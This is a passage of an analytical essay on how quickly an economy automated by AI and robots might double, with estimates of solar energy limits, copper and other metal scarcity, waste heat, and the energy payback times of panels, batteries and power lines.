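Forethought estimates an initial doubling time of about a year in two simpler ways. The first compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers' value added was just under half the value of their buildings and equipment, so they would need about two years to produce the equivalent of that capital. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less, mainly because they think capable AI could make factories two to four times as productive.

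That adjustment is generous. Binder's evidence on management suggests a gain of 10% to 15%, which would leave the estimate close to two years. The comparison also covers only manufacturing, while Binder's tables include the capital-intensive mines and power stations that supply the factories.

The second method is to estimate how soon a robot would pay for itself. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that a manual worker earns $40,000 a year, and that a robot would work three times as many hours and be twice as productive per hour. The robot would do work worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

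But that price includes only a small charge for the factory that made the robot. If a factory's cost is normally spread over ten years, and the number of robots doubles every year, each robot's share of that cost is about ten times as large. Factories also take far longer than a few weeks to build. These corrections raise the estimate to one or two years. Davidson and Hadshar then reduce it to a year or less, because AI would remove the cost of human engineers and managers. They put less weight on this method than on the first.

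In the same research note, they also give a less definite estimate than "about a year", describing the initial doubling time as "on the order of a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years, but with human workers and ordinary levels of investment. A first doubling in one to three years would fit most of this evidence.

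Davidson and Hadshar also expect a large one-time gain from AI directing human workers, before robots take over the work. They guess that better instructions could double what each worker produces, better organisation could triple what companies produce, and former office workers could double the manual workforce. Together, these would raise physical output about tenfold. That estimate is probably too high, because twice as many workers with the same machines would not produce twice as much. In the textbook formula with constant returns to scale, doubling labour alone raises output by 59%.

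### How fast growth might eventually become

Forethought argues that growth could later become much faster because small things are quicker to build. A small machine contains less material and has more surface area relative to its volume for taking material in. Some bacteria double in hours. If engineers could build machines on that scale, and those machines could assemble other products, the physical economy might double in days or weeks. The Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill, calls this last stage "atomically precise manufacturing" and discusses the case for doubling every week.

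Because bacteria may be too simple to build complicated things, Davidson and Hadshar look at animals with brains. A fruit fly takes about a week to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. In ideal conditions, two flies could become about 200 in eight days. Rats, which are stronger and more intelligent, can double their numbers in about six weeks.

These animals show that complicated physical systems can copy themselves quickly. But flies and rats eat sugars, fats and proteins that other organisms have already made. An economy of tiny machines would have to make its own ingredients, as well as metals, chips and power equipment, which no animal produces. Binder's calculation uses existing machines, but nobody has built the kind that Davidson and Hadshar have in mind. A doubling time of days or weeks is therefore a guess about what very advanced technology might allow,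 and is weak evidence about the first decade after human-level AI.

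## How much energy and ore is there to use?

Sunlight falling on land could supply about 300 times as much energy as people use now, enough for energy use to double eight times. Some metals would run short sooner. An economy five times the size of today's would need more copper than geologists have so far identified, although aluminium could replace copper in most uses. Neither limit would prevent an industrial explosion from starting, but an economy that doubled every year would reach both within about a decade.

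### How much power panels could deliver

People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (2 × 10^13 watts). Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, some 8,500 times as much. Air and clouds reflect or absorb nearly half of it on the way down.

The power that panels could deliver is

area × average sunlight × efficiency

The Earth has about 1.5 × 10^14 square metres of land. A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Binder assumes panels that convert 25% of sunlight under test conditions and lose a fifth of that to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves 20%. Each square metre of panel delivers 40 watts, so panels covering all the land would deliver 6 × 10^15 watts. This estimate is somewhat high, because Antarctica and the cloudier regions receive less than 200 watts per square metre. The Earth's surface including oceans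 is a little over three times as large and would deliver about 2 × 10^16 watts.

| Area covered | Power (terawatts) | Multiple of today's energy use | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of land | 60 | 3 | 1.6 |
| All deserts (a third of land) | 2,000 | 100 | 6.6 |
| All land | 6,000 | 300 | 8.2 |
| Whole surface | 20,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth, with no losses | 170,000 | 8,500 | 13 |

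If energy use doubled every year, the last column would also be the number of years until the economy needed that much power. Covering the oceans as well as the land would add less than two years. By contrast, US energy use has grown by 2.9% a year since 1650, according to a calculation by the physicist Thomas Murphy in Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*. At that rate, ten doublings would take about 240 years.

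Errors in these figures change the answer very little. If panels delivered half as much as Binder assumes, the economy would reach each limit one year earlier. Another error makes the limits look closer than they are, because most of today's 20 terawatts is heat from burning fuel, and electric machines waste much less energy than engines do. Binder assumes that one unit of electricity can replace three units of fuel, which could add at most about one and a half doublings of growth.

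An economy ten times as large as today's would need solar panels on only about 3% of land, even if its energy use grew as fast as its output. A shortage of sunlight therefore can't keep growth ordinary after human-level AI. It could end rapid growth only after the economy had doubled several times.

### A thousand times today's energy

In a 2020 essay, Shulman estimated that solar platforms covering the Earth could supply about a thousand times as much energy as civilisation uses. He assumed more efficient panels than Binder did but allowed for greater losses to clouds and low sun, and so reached the same multiple as in the table.

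He also estimated that these panels would produce more than a hundred times as much energy as all the world's plants and algae. Photosynthesis uses only about half of the frequencies in sunlight, and even the most efficient plants capture just 3–6% of the energy at their peak. Commercial panels capture more than 20%, and the best laboratory cells capture 39% in ordinary sunlight. Panels also don't need nutrients or rain, whereas plants grow poorly on most of the Earth's surface because much of the ocean lacks nutrients and a third of the land is desert.

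Plants store energy in chemicals, while ordinary solar panels produce electricity. For a fairer comparison, Shulman cites a 2011 study of panels that split water to make hydrogen. These panels stored 10–11% of the sunlight's energy, compared with 5–7% for algae in ideal conditions and 4.3% for the best crops in their peak season.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Shulman calculated the same limit per person. Capturing 5–10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would provide each person with about a million watts. A human brain runs on 20 watts and a human body on 100, so a million watts could run 50,000 AI workers as efficient as brains or 10,000 robots as efficient as bodies. Today's machines are far less efficient. Todd assumes a robot draws 300 watts, three times as much as a human body, not counting the computers that control it.

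Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a higher figure of a 3,000-fold increase in energy from solar power on Earth. With a starting point of 20 terawatts, that would require converting about two-thirds of the sunlight that reaches the surface, which is well above the efficiency of any existing panel. But at one doubling a year, growing from 1,000-fold to 3,000-fold would take only about a year and a half.

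Shulman qualifies his estimate. Floating panels on lakes cost at least 10–15% more than panels on land, and rough seas would raise the cost further. He thinks covering the planet would make sense only after the economy had grown enormously, for example through AI and robots. Solar power must also be cheap enough to pay for storage. The energy lost in storage would not change the conclusion. If half of all solar power went through batteries that returned 55% of it, like the iron-air batteries Binder considers, the economy would lose about 22% of its supply, or a little over a third of a doubling. Moving power from deserts to distant factories would take a lot of metal, which affects how fast solar power can grow more than how large it could become.

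### How much solar power there is now

The world had nearly 3 terawatts of solar panels at the end of 2025, up from 2.3 terawatts a year earlier, according to estimates in *Snapshot 2026* (de l’Epine, Dominguèz and colleagues, 2026). It puts the year's additions at 698 gigawatts (0.7 terawatts). *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives almost the same figures.

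Other estimates of the additions are lower. The trade body SolarPower Europe counted 664 gigawatts (PV Tech). The think tank Ember counted 647 (PV Tech, *Global solar PV installations reached 647GW in 2025*), and the International Energy Agency counted just over 600 (PV Tech, *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*, 2026). Much of the disagreement is probably about China, which installed around 60% of the new panels. IEA PVPS's *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026) estimates China's additions at 415 gigawatts, which is higher than the official figure.

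These figures measure what panels produce in full sun. Panels worldwide average roughly an eighth of that over day and night, so 3 terawatts of panels supply a little under 0.4 terawatts. That is more than 10% of the world's electricity but only about 2% of its energy. Covering all the land with Binder's panels would require about 37,500 terawatts of capacity, nearly 14 doublings from today. Installing that much would take more than 50,000 years at the 2025 pace, or about 36 years if capacity kept growing by 30% a year, as it did in 2025.

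However, growth in solar installations is slowing. SolarPower Europe reports that annual additions rose by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. For 2026, it expects 612 gigawatts in its medium scenario, 8% less than in 2025, and 724 gigawatts in its high scenario, according to TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead*. In the medium scenario, total capacity reaches 6.6 terawatts by 2030, so it would take more than four years to double.

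Factories could already make about twice as many panels as they ship, so a shortage of panels does not explain the slowdown. According to pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges* (2026), the main obstacles in a growing number of markets are permits, grid connections and congested power lines. When a region has many panels, their midday output can also exceed demand, so that prices turn negative or operators switch panels off. An automated economy could build its own grid and batteries, or run some of its factories only in daylight. But recent experience shows that cheap panels alone don't guarantee fast growth in solar power.

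### Oil, coal and nuclear power

Fossil fuels could power the first few doublings of the economy, but oil would run short early. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that a third of the oil extracted so far, about 500 billion barrels, went into making the buildings, machines and infrastructure that exist today. An economy four times as large would need three more sets of that capital, and making them would take about 1,500 billion barrels, which is all the remaining recoverable oil.

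This calculation leaves no oil for driving, heating or making plastics during the expansion. Binder estimates that one doubling would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels with those uses included. Companies can already make liquid fuel from gas and coal, but they would have to expand this industry enormously to replace oil.

Natural gas would last longer. People have used about 16% of it, and Binder calculates that supplies would become tight once the economy reached eight to ten times its present size. Coal is even more plentiful, with more than 10,000 billion tonnes recoverable, about 25 times what people have dug up so far. The limit on burning coal is its effect on the climate. An economy that burned ten times as much fossil fuel as today's would emit as much carbon dioxide each year as today's economy emits in a decade.

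To avoid this, an economy would have to switch to cleaner power within its first two or three doublings. Binder considers wind and hydropower too limited for a much larger economy. Nuclear fission could in principle supply enough energy, but reactors are large and slow to build. Fusion might be slower to expand for the same reason, and no working fusion power plant exists yet.

### Waste heat

Even a clean and unlimited fuel would eventually overheat the planet if energy use kept growing, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. People now use 20 terawatts, or about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Greenhouse gases trap dozens of times as much heat.

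If nuclear plants supplied 100 times today's energy, their heat would add about 4 watts per square metre. This is roughly the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which climate scientists expect to warm the Earth by around 3°C. At 1,000 times today's energy, the planet would have to warm by about 10°C to radiate the extra heat away, not counting the extra warming from melting ice and added water vapour. Energy use could therefore double only about six or seven times, if fission or fusion supplied it, before the heat alone became a climate problem as serious as carbon dioxide is now.

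Much of the sunlight that solar panels absorb would have warmed the ground anyway, so they add heat only if they are darker than what they cover. Shulman notes that panels reflect about as much light as the Earth's surface does on average, but that covering ice and snow with them would warm the planet unless people made other surfaces more reflective.

Solar panels in deserts would also heat the planet. Bright sand reflects about a third of the sunlight and a panel about a tenth, so the panel absorbs roughly an extra quarter of the sunlight while turning a fifth into electricity. Per unit of electricity, desert solar would therefore add about as much heat as using electricity from a nuclear plant, not counting the heat released at the plant itself. Panels over dark ocean or forest would add very little heat.

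Power stations in space could avoid these limits if most of their energy were used there. Shulman told Wiblin that the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times as much solar energy as the Earth. Using it would require moving much of industry off the planet, so this energy matters more for what could follow an industrial explosion than for how one could begin.

### Reserves are not all the ore there is

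Reserves are the part of a mineral deposit that companies could extract profitably at the time of the estimate. Resources also include deposits that might become worth mining, and sometimes deposits that geologists expect to exist but haven't found. USGS (2026), the US Geological Survey's annual review of minerals, compares reserves to a company's working inventory. World copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Miners have since extracted about 712 million tonnes, yet reserves have risen to 980 million.

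So an economy that needed more metal than present reserves contain would not necessarily run out. But companies had more than fifty years to find the extra copper. In an economy that doubled every year, they would have to find and develop deposits far faster, or rely on poorer ones they already knew about.

### Copper and falling ore grades

Ore grade is the share of metal in the rock. Copper mines dug ore with a grade of about 2% in 1900, and today they dig ore of about 0.5%. A mine has to process 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper at a grade of 0.5%, and 400 tonnes at 0.25%.

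Miners crush and grind the rock, then separate out the copper minerals to make a concentrate that is about 30% copper, which goes to a smelter. Smelting costs the same whatever the ore's original grade, so only the cost of mining and grinding rises as ore gets poorer. Binder assumes that this cost doubles when the grade halves.

Some published estimates are higher than his assumption and others are lower. Fizaine and Court (2015) compared 34 metals and found that halving the ore grade raises total energy use by about half, because the total includes smelting. Koppelaar and Koppelaar (2016) found a steeper rise for mining and grinding alone, because miners have to grind poorer ore more finely.

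Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. An economy that used copper as today's does would need another 800 million tonnes to double in size. According to *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), known deposits contain 1.5 billion tonnes of unmined copper, including most of the reserves, and deposits not yet found may contain another 3.5 billion. The table combines these figures with Binder's estimates of the ore grades that miners would have to work.

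| Size of economy | Additional copper needed | Copper available | Grade of the poorest ore mined | Mining capital per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 0.8 billion tonnes | Within present reserves | 0.37% | About 1.4 times today's |
| 5 times | 3.2 billion tonnes | All known deposits and about half of the undiscovered copper | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times | 7.2 billion tonnes | More than all known and undiscovered deposits | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

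The estimate for a tenfold economy is too optimistic. Binder accepts that his method probably fails by that point, but the total amount of copper is a bigger problem than the ore grade. Even if miners found and extracted all 5 billion tonnes, the world would have only enough copper for an economy about seven times as large as today's. To grow further, it would have to use less copper per unit of output.

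The speed of mining could be a problem even earlier. Mines produce about 23 million tonnes of copper a year, and doubling the whole economy in a year would take 35 times that much. An automated economy could manage with less at first, since it would mostly expand mines, factories and power plants rather than homes and shops.

### Skinner's barrier and aluminium

In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that the cost of scarce metals stops rising smoothly once ore gets poor enough. Some of a metal such as copper forms separate mineral grains, which miners can free by crushing the rock. The rest is scattered as single atoms inside ordinary rock minerals, which miners would have to break down chemically to extract the metal. Very little ore falls between these two forms.

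For copper, the barrier is probably at a grade of about 0.1%. Estimates of the energy needed to extract copper below that grade range from 100 to 1,000 times the energy needed above it. Conventional methods may stop working at a higher grade, around 0.2%. Nickel, cobalt, zinc, tin, lead, silver and gold should have similar barriers. Iron, aluminium, silicon, magnesium, titanium and manganese are common enough that they should not have one.

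The barrier makes substitutes essential, and the best one for copper is aluminium. It makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, and most overhead power lines already use it. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs only half as much. By Binder's figures, producing a kilogram of copper takes 37 megajoules and producing the half-kilogram of aluminium that could replace it takes 38, so the two wires already require about the same energy.

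Flanagan lists power cables, electrical equipment, car radiators and refrigeration tubes among the products in which aluminium can replace copper. Plastic can replace copper in pipes, and optical fibre can replace it in telephone and data lines. Electric motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large as those wound with copper, which would be a nuisance in a robot's hand but acceptable in most factory machines.

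Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity. Smelting enough aluminium to replace all the copper the world mines each year would take about 20 gigawatts, a thousandth of the world's energy use. A shortage of copper therefore probably wouldn't stop growth, though it would force engineers to redesign many products.

Iron reserves hold about 88 billion tonnes of metal, and even the poorest ores are about half as rich as the best, so steel would stay cheap for many doublings. Nickel would be harder to supply, because only 1.7% of the world's nickel is in the richest tenth of its ores. Nodules on the Pacific seabed hold about 270 million tonnes of nickel, roughly twice the reserves on land, but nobody mines them commercially yet.

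Dysprosium, which helps the magnets in compact motors withstand heat, occurs mixed with much larger amounts of other rare earths. A robot industry might have to process 50 to 100 tons of material for each ton of dysprosium it wanted, or use iron-based ferrite magnets, which are only about a tenth as strong by the usual measure.

Even so, Binder calculates that poorer metal ores would lower the maximum growth rate only slightly over the first several doublings, from 0.79 a year to about 0.77. That figure does not account for a metal with no good substitute running out.

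### Metals for solar power

Binder also calculates how much of each element a very large solar power system would need. His hypothetical design uses thin plastic panels, iron-air batteries and long aluminium power lines, and would quickly generate as much energy as it took to build. The panels capture light with perovskites, crystals that in this design contain lead, tin, iodine and caesium.

The next table uses his quantities to show how much average power the system could provide before it used up the supply of each element, if no other industry used any.

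| Element and supply | Million tonnes | Power supported (terawatts) | Multiple of today's energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium, reserves | At most 0.19 | About 60 | 3 |
| Iodine, reserves | 6.3 | About 70 | 3.5 |
| Tin, reserves | 6 | About 480 | 24 |
| Nickel, reserves | 140 | About 540 | 27 |
| Copper, reserves | 980 | About 1,100 | 55 |
| Copper, all known deposits | 1,500 | About 1,700 | 85 |
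| Copper, including undiscovered deposits | 5,000 | About 5,700 | 280 |

Caesium would run short first, after fewer than two doublings of today's energy use. Most applications use only a few grams, and many users have switched to other materials because so little is available (Tuck, *Cesium*, 2026). Such a small market gives companies little reason to look for more, so known reserves may be a poor guide to how much exists. But relying on large new finds would be risky. Binder thinks perovskite panels without caesium should be possible. Manufacturers could also keep making silicon panels, which take longer to generate as much energy as was used to make them.

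Cost would limit the supply of iodine more than quantity would, because seawater contains more than 10,000 times as much as present reserves. Tin is a bigger problem. Binder says it would become a limit near 1,000 terawatts, but by his own figures present reserves would support only about half that. Nickel, which his batteries need, would run short at almost the same point, though known resources are at least two and a half times as large as reserves.

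Binder claims that copper would become a limit only after solar panels had covered most of the land. This is true only if miners find and extract nearly all the undiscovered copper. Present reserves contain enough copper for panels on about 18% of the land, and known deposits contain enough for about 28%. Covering 18% of the land would still provide 55 times today's energy, so the energy supply could double almost six times before miners needed copper beyond present reserves. Other industries would need copper too, so the limit would come sooner unless they switched to aluminium.

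These quantities are enough to build the system once. Binder designs it to last a single year, so its owners would have to recycle nearly all the metal or mine a similar amount each year. At 1,000 terawatts, the system would contain about 880 million tonnes of copper. If recyclers lost 5% of that a year, mines would have to replace about 44 million tonnes annually, almost twice what the world's mines produce now.

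## How long does solar power take to repay the energy spent on it?

A solar panel takes about a year to generate as much energy as manufacturers spent making it. Binder calculates that an automated economy running on today's panels could double every 1.4 years at best. Binder has also designed a much lighter solar power system that would generate the energy spent making it in about ten days, but it relies on a type of solar cell that no company yet makes on a large scale.

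### Why payback limits growth

Energy payback time is how long an energy system must run to deliver as much energy as it took to build. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and delivers 10 MJ a day. Its payback time is ten days.

A field of 100 such panels delivers 1,000 MJ a day, enough to make ten more. If all the energy goes into new panels, the field grows by 10% a day and doubles in about a week. Free labour and free machinery couldn't make it grow faster, because the energy for each new panel has to come from the panels already there. In general, a system with a payback time of T years can't grow faster than 1/T a year, so it needs at least 0.69 × T years to double. If other industries use half the energy, the maximum growth rate halves.

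Solar power can grow faster than this limit while fossil fuels supply the energy to make panels. The limit applies once an economy has to make its panels with solar energy.

Energy return on investment (EROI) is the energy a system delivers over its life divided by the energy spent to build and run it. EROI shows how much of its output an established energy system must spend on replacing itself, but how fast a new system can expand depends on its energy payback time. A panel that lasts 30 years and repays its energy in one year has an EROI of about 30. A plastic film that lasts one year and repays its energy in ten days has a similar EROI, about 36, but could multiply 36 times as fast.

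### Two ways to count electricity

Most published payback times measure energy as fuel, which is called primary energy. They count a panel's output as the fuel that conventional power stations would have needed to generate the same electricity. *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV Systems* (Stucki, Götz and colleagues, 2024) follows this convention. Philipps and Warmuth assume that power stations turn 35% of their fuel's energy into electricity, so each kilowatt-hour from a panel counts as nearly three kilowatt-hours of primary energy.

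The convention makes sense when solar panels replace coal. An economy that ran only on solar power would have no fuel to save, so its growth would depend on the electricity that panels deliver.

Suppose a panel's payback time is one year in primary energy. Making it then took as much energy as is in the fuel needed to generate a year of its output, which is 2.9 times the output itself. If the factories used only electricity, they used one year's output, and the payback time in electricity is also one year. If they used only heat from burning fuel, and electric furnaces would need just as much energy, the payback time in electricity is 2.9 years. Real factories use both, so the true figure is between one and 2.9 years.

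### How long today's panels take

*Environmental life cycle assessment of electricity from PV systems* (Frischknecht, 2022) gives payback times for four kinds of panel on a European roof, based on data for 2021. Location matters more than the type of panel. The same Chinese-made silicon panel would repay its energy more than three times as fast in India as in Canada, according to pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021). All figures in the table use the primary-energy convention.

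| Panel | Location | Payback time (years) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadmium telluride, a thin film | Europe | 0.9 | Frischknecht |
| Silicon, single-crystal or multi-crystal | Europe | 1.2 | Frischknecht |
| Copper indium selenide, a thin film | Europe | 1.3 | Frischknecht |
| European-made panels | Southern Europe | 0.9 | Philipps and Warmuth |
| European-made panels | Northern Europe | 1.1 | Philipps and Warmuth |
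| Chinese-made silicon | India | 0.44 | pv magazine |
| Chinese-made silicon | Canada | 1.42 | pv magazine |

Sunlight explains only part of the difference in payback time between India and Canada. The convention also counts each kilowatt-hour of solar electricity as saving more fuel where power stations are inefficient. A self-sufficient solar economy would have no fuel to save, so the Indian figure doesn't mean that solar power there could double every four months.

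Panels have improved mainly because manufacturers use less material. Philipps and Warmuth report that the silicon in a panel fell from about 16 grams per watt in 2004 to about 2 grams in 2024. Over 24 years, the energy payback time of silicon panels fell by 12.8% with each doubling of cumulative production.

At that rate, it would take 26 more doublings to cut the payback time from a year to ten days. Covering all the world's land with panels would take only about 14 doublings, which would cut the payback time to about eight weeks. Ordinary learning would therefore help a lot, but a ten-day payback would require a different kind of panel.

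### What the published figures leave out

Stucki and colleagues count the panel, its cables and mounting, the installation, and the inverter, which converts the panel's direct current into the alternating current that homes use. They leave out batteries and long-distance power lines, which is reasonable for a house that already has a grid connection and gets its power from other sources at night. An economy that relied on solar power would also have to build storage and power lines.

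The energy used to build the factory also counts toward a panel's energy payback time. IEA PVPS's *Methodology Guidelines on Life Cycle Assessment of Photovoltaic* (2020) call for analysts to state how long they assume a manufacturing plant will last. Building a plant that makes panels for decades adds very little energy to each one. But in an economy that doubles every year, each panel has to account for a much larger share of the energy used to build its factory, just as each robot does.

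The assumed lifetime also changes EROI, though not payback time. Philipps and Warmuth calculate that a system in Sicily with a one-year payback would return twenty times the energy spent on it in 20 years. If it lasted the 30 years that IEA PVPS recommends assuming, it would return nearly thirty times the energy spent on it.

### The dispute over low returns

In 2016 Ferruccio Ferroni and Robert Hopkirk estimated that solar panels in places with moderate sunshine, such as Switzerland, return only about 0.8 units of energy for each unit spent on them. If so, solar power there would consume more energy than it supplied. Their estimate included the energy used for labour, capital and coping with solar power's irregular output, which conventional studies leave out. Marco Raugei and colleagues replied in 2017 that Ferroni and Hopkirk had used outdated data and counted some energy twice, and that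 the true return was about ten times as high.

An EROI of 0.8 for a panel that lasts 25 years would mean a payback time of 31 years. As a separate check, Binder's input-output tables, which cover the whole supply chain, give 1.6 years. The objection about labour is also weaker for an automated economy, because robots and computers would do the work and Binder includes the cost of both.

Storage is a better reason for concern. *Climbing the Energy Ladder* (Lemoine, 2025) cites two studies that put the EROI of a complete renewable energy system at around 5, and others that find returns are high and should keep rising. Estimates of the lowest EROI on which a society could run range from 1.1 to 15. Some fear a "net energy cliff", where producing energy takes so much energy that too little remains for everything else.

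The difference matters a great deal for fast growth. If equipment lasts 30 years, an EROI of 5 means a payback time of about six years. That limits growth to 0.17 a year, less than six times today's rate. Growing at ten times today's rate, or 0.3 a year, requires a payback time of 3.3 years or less, which means an EROI of at least 9. These limits are rough because batteries don't last 30 years, and equipment with a shorter life has a shorter payback time at the same EROI. Still, an energy system could supply a stable society comfortably but repay its energy far too slowly to support an industrial explosion.

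### A solar economy with today's panels

Binder extends the idea of payback to every industry. An industry's payback time is how long its equipment must run to make enough of its own product to replace that equipment, along with everything its suppliers use. For steel, this includes the steel in the mills and in the machines and trucks that serve them.

He compares an economy that uses today's mix of energy sources with one in which electricity replaces fossil fuels and large solar farms generate all the electricity. In both, robots and AI do all the work, factories run day and night except for necessary stops, and companies no longer buy things that only human workers need.

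| Industry | Payback with today's energy | Payback with solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 30 days | 572 days |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Maximum growth rate of the whole economy** | **1.15 a year** | **0.48 a year** |

Every industry in the fossil-fuel economy has a payback time of six weeks or less, yet the economy as a whole needs about seven months to double, because each payback time covers only one product and a growing economy has to make all of them at once. If energy cost nothing, the maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year.

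In the solar economy, power limits growth far more than anything else. Its payback time of 1.6 years caps growth at 0.64 a year, and accounting for everything else lowers this to 0.48. Solar farms have such a long payback time because their owners pay for nearly all the energy up front, when they buy the equipment. A gas-fired power station needs much less equipment for the same output, and its energy is already in the fuel.

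Growth of 0.48 a year is 16 times today's rate. If people consumed half of the output left after replacing worn-out equipment, growth would be about eight times today's rate, slightly below the tenfold increase that counts as transformative. With present solar technology, then, whether growth would be transformative could depend on how much people consumed.

### A solar farm designed to last one year

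Today's panels are heavy because they have to survive decades of weather. Philipps and Warmuth give the weight of a typical panel as 11.6 kilograms per square metre. Glass makes up two-thirds of that, the aluminium frame about an eighth, and the silicon cells less than 3%.

Binder asks how little material a solar power system would need if it only had to last a year. He developed the design with Claude's help and allows for decades of engineering progress. His panel is a plastic film that weighs about 0.1 kilograms per square metre, less than a hundredth as much as a normal panel. Robots would unroll it across the ground and fasten it with steel staples.

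Two layers of perovskite inside the film turn light into electricity. The upper layer absorbs visible light, and the lower one absorbs the infrared that passes through. Each is half a micrometre thick, compared with 140 micrometres for a silicon wafer. Only about 7% of the energy needed to make the film goes into the perovskite. Nearly half goes into the plastic sheets, and much of the rest goes into thin layers of aluminium oxide that keep out moisture.

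By itself, the film would repay its energy in little more than a day. The equipment that carries and stores the power takes much longer. For each watt of average power delivered 1,000 kilometres away, day and night, the system takes 0.90 MJ to build:

- **Panels:** 0.15 MJ
- **Cables, converters and power lines:** 0.57 MJ
- **Batteries:** 0.17 MJ

One watt delivers 0.0864 MJ a day, so the payback time is 10.4 days. Nearly two-thirds of the energy invested goes into electrical equipment, most of which the published studies of rooftop panels leave out.

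The lines are bare aluminium cables on steel towers. They run at a very high voltage, which lowers the current and so allows thinner cables. A line without storage would have to carry all the power during daylight, and because losses rise with the square of the current, it would need about 2.5 times as much aluminium. Over long distances, adding batteries therefore takes less energy than building thicker lines.

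| Transmission distance | Payback without storage (days) | Payback with storage (days) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| 100 km | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 500 km | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 | 10.4 |
| 3,000 km | 43.1 | 28.4 |

Binder chooses iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into metallic iron as they charge and let it rust as they discharge. They return only about 55% of the energy put into them, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion batteries. But iron ore costs almost nothing, and a lithium-ion battery needs about ten times as much material to store the same energy. Making up for the losses takes about a third more panels, which is a small addition because panels so quickly generate the energy used to make them.

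The panels' one-year life would be only a small drawback. If the system doubled every 16 days, it would grow from today's world energy use to covering all the land in about four months, before the first panels wore out. After that, replacing everything once a year would take only about 3% of the energy the system produced.

Better engineering could shorten the payback time further, but no process can turn ore into metal with less than a certain minimum of energy. If every material took only its minimum, the system with storage and a 1,000-kilometre line would repay its energy in 3.4 days. Reaching that point is unrealistic, because the best iron and aluminium plants still use up to about twice the minimum, and that ratio has barely changed in decades.

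### Factories and delays

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the system to double in about a week. This estimate leaves out the delay between spending energy and getting any back, and the energy needed to build factories.

The delays are short in Binder's design because robots do the work and every factory is next to its suppliers. Processing and installing materials takes 2.4 days on average, much of it spent waiting for sunrise. This delay raises the doubling time from 7 to 9 days.

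The energy spent building factories matters more. In Binder's example, an aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 million MJ to build, and the metal it makes in a year takes about 62 million MJ to produce. The cell must run for 16 days before making its metal has used as much energy as building the cell did. Over a full year, building the cell adds about 4% to the energy used to make the metal. But if the whole system doubles every 13 days, the average cell is only 19 days old, and building it adds about 85% to the energy used to make its metal so far.

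Binder makes the same calculation for 36 processes. The maximum growth rate g, per day, then follows from

T × g + C × g² = 1

where T is the payback time without factories, 10.4 days, and C measures how much the factories add. For this system C is 154, and about half of that comes from smelting aluminium and making transmission towers. The equation gives growth of 0.054 a day, a doubling time of 13 days. Once Binder also includes the delays and the time to build the factories, the doubling time is 16 days.

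Claude estimated, rather than measured, what each factory would consist of and how long it would take to build. To check these estimates, Binder replaces the light factories in his design with the equipment American industry uses now. The doubling time, before any delays, rises from 13 days to 32, so the conclusion that a power system could double within weeks doesn't depend on unusually light factories.

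He also assumes robots could build most of the factories in two to three weeks, whereas most factories now take one to two years. If each took a year, and construction used energy at a steady rate, his method would give a doubling time of about seven weeks. That is much longer than 16 days, but still a tenth of the doubling time of the solar economy with today's panels.

### What nobody has shown to work

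The largest uncertainty is the perovskite film. In laboratories, small cells with two perovskite layers have converted 28% of sunlight into electricity, and Binder assumes 25% for a whole panel. Manufacturers don't yet make such panels on a large scale. Moisture also damages perovskite, and a thin plastic film might not protect it for a year outdoors.

Lower efficiency or a shorter life would not slow the system's growth much. If the film generated half as much power as Binder assumes, the system would need twice as many panels, but panels account for so little of the energy spent on the system that the payback time would rise only from 10 days to about 12. If the film lasted only three months, the system would be about fifty times larger by the time the first panels failed, so replacing them would hardly slow its growth. But if no thin film worked outdoors, engineers would have to use silicon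 panels, which take about a year to repay the energy spent making them.

Iron-air batteries are also unproven. They need a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, well under a year. Simpler catalysts would lower the battery's efficiency from 55% to about 50%. If iron-air batteries failed completely and lithium-ion batteries took ten times as much energy to make, the payback time would be about four weeks.

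Binder doesn't trust the exact figures, but he thinks a payback time of around ten days is fairly robust because the energy is spread over many materials and parts. His argument is convincing for the power lines and cables, which use ordinary metals, but less convincing for the film, since every other estimate assumes that the film works.

Even if the power system doubled in 16 days and energy were free, the whole economy would need at least five and a half months to double, because machine tools, steel and other equipment would then limit growth. He suspects that robots, vehicles and chips would be harder to speed up than power, because they have longer supply chains. The design suggests that solar power need not hold growth down to 0.48 a year.

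### Robots that build panels, and panels that power robots

Lemoine reaches a related result in a standard economic growth model. In the model, people save a fixed share of output, and technology never improves. Labour, machinery and energy together produce the goods people consume. Each solar panel supplies a constant flow of energy until it wears out, with no nights or need for storage, and good sites for panels are never scarce.

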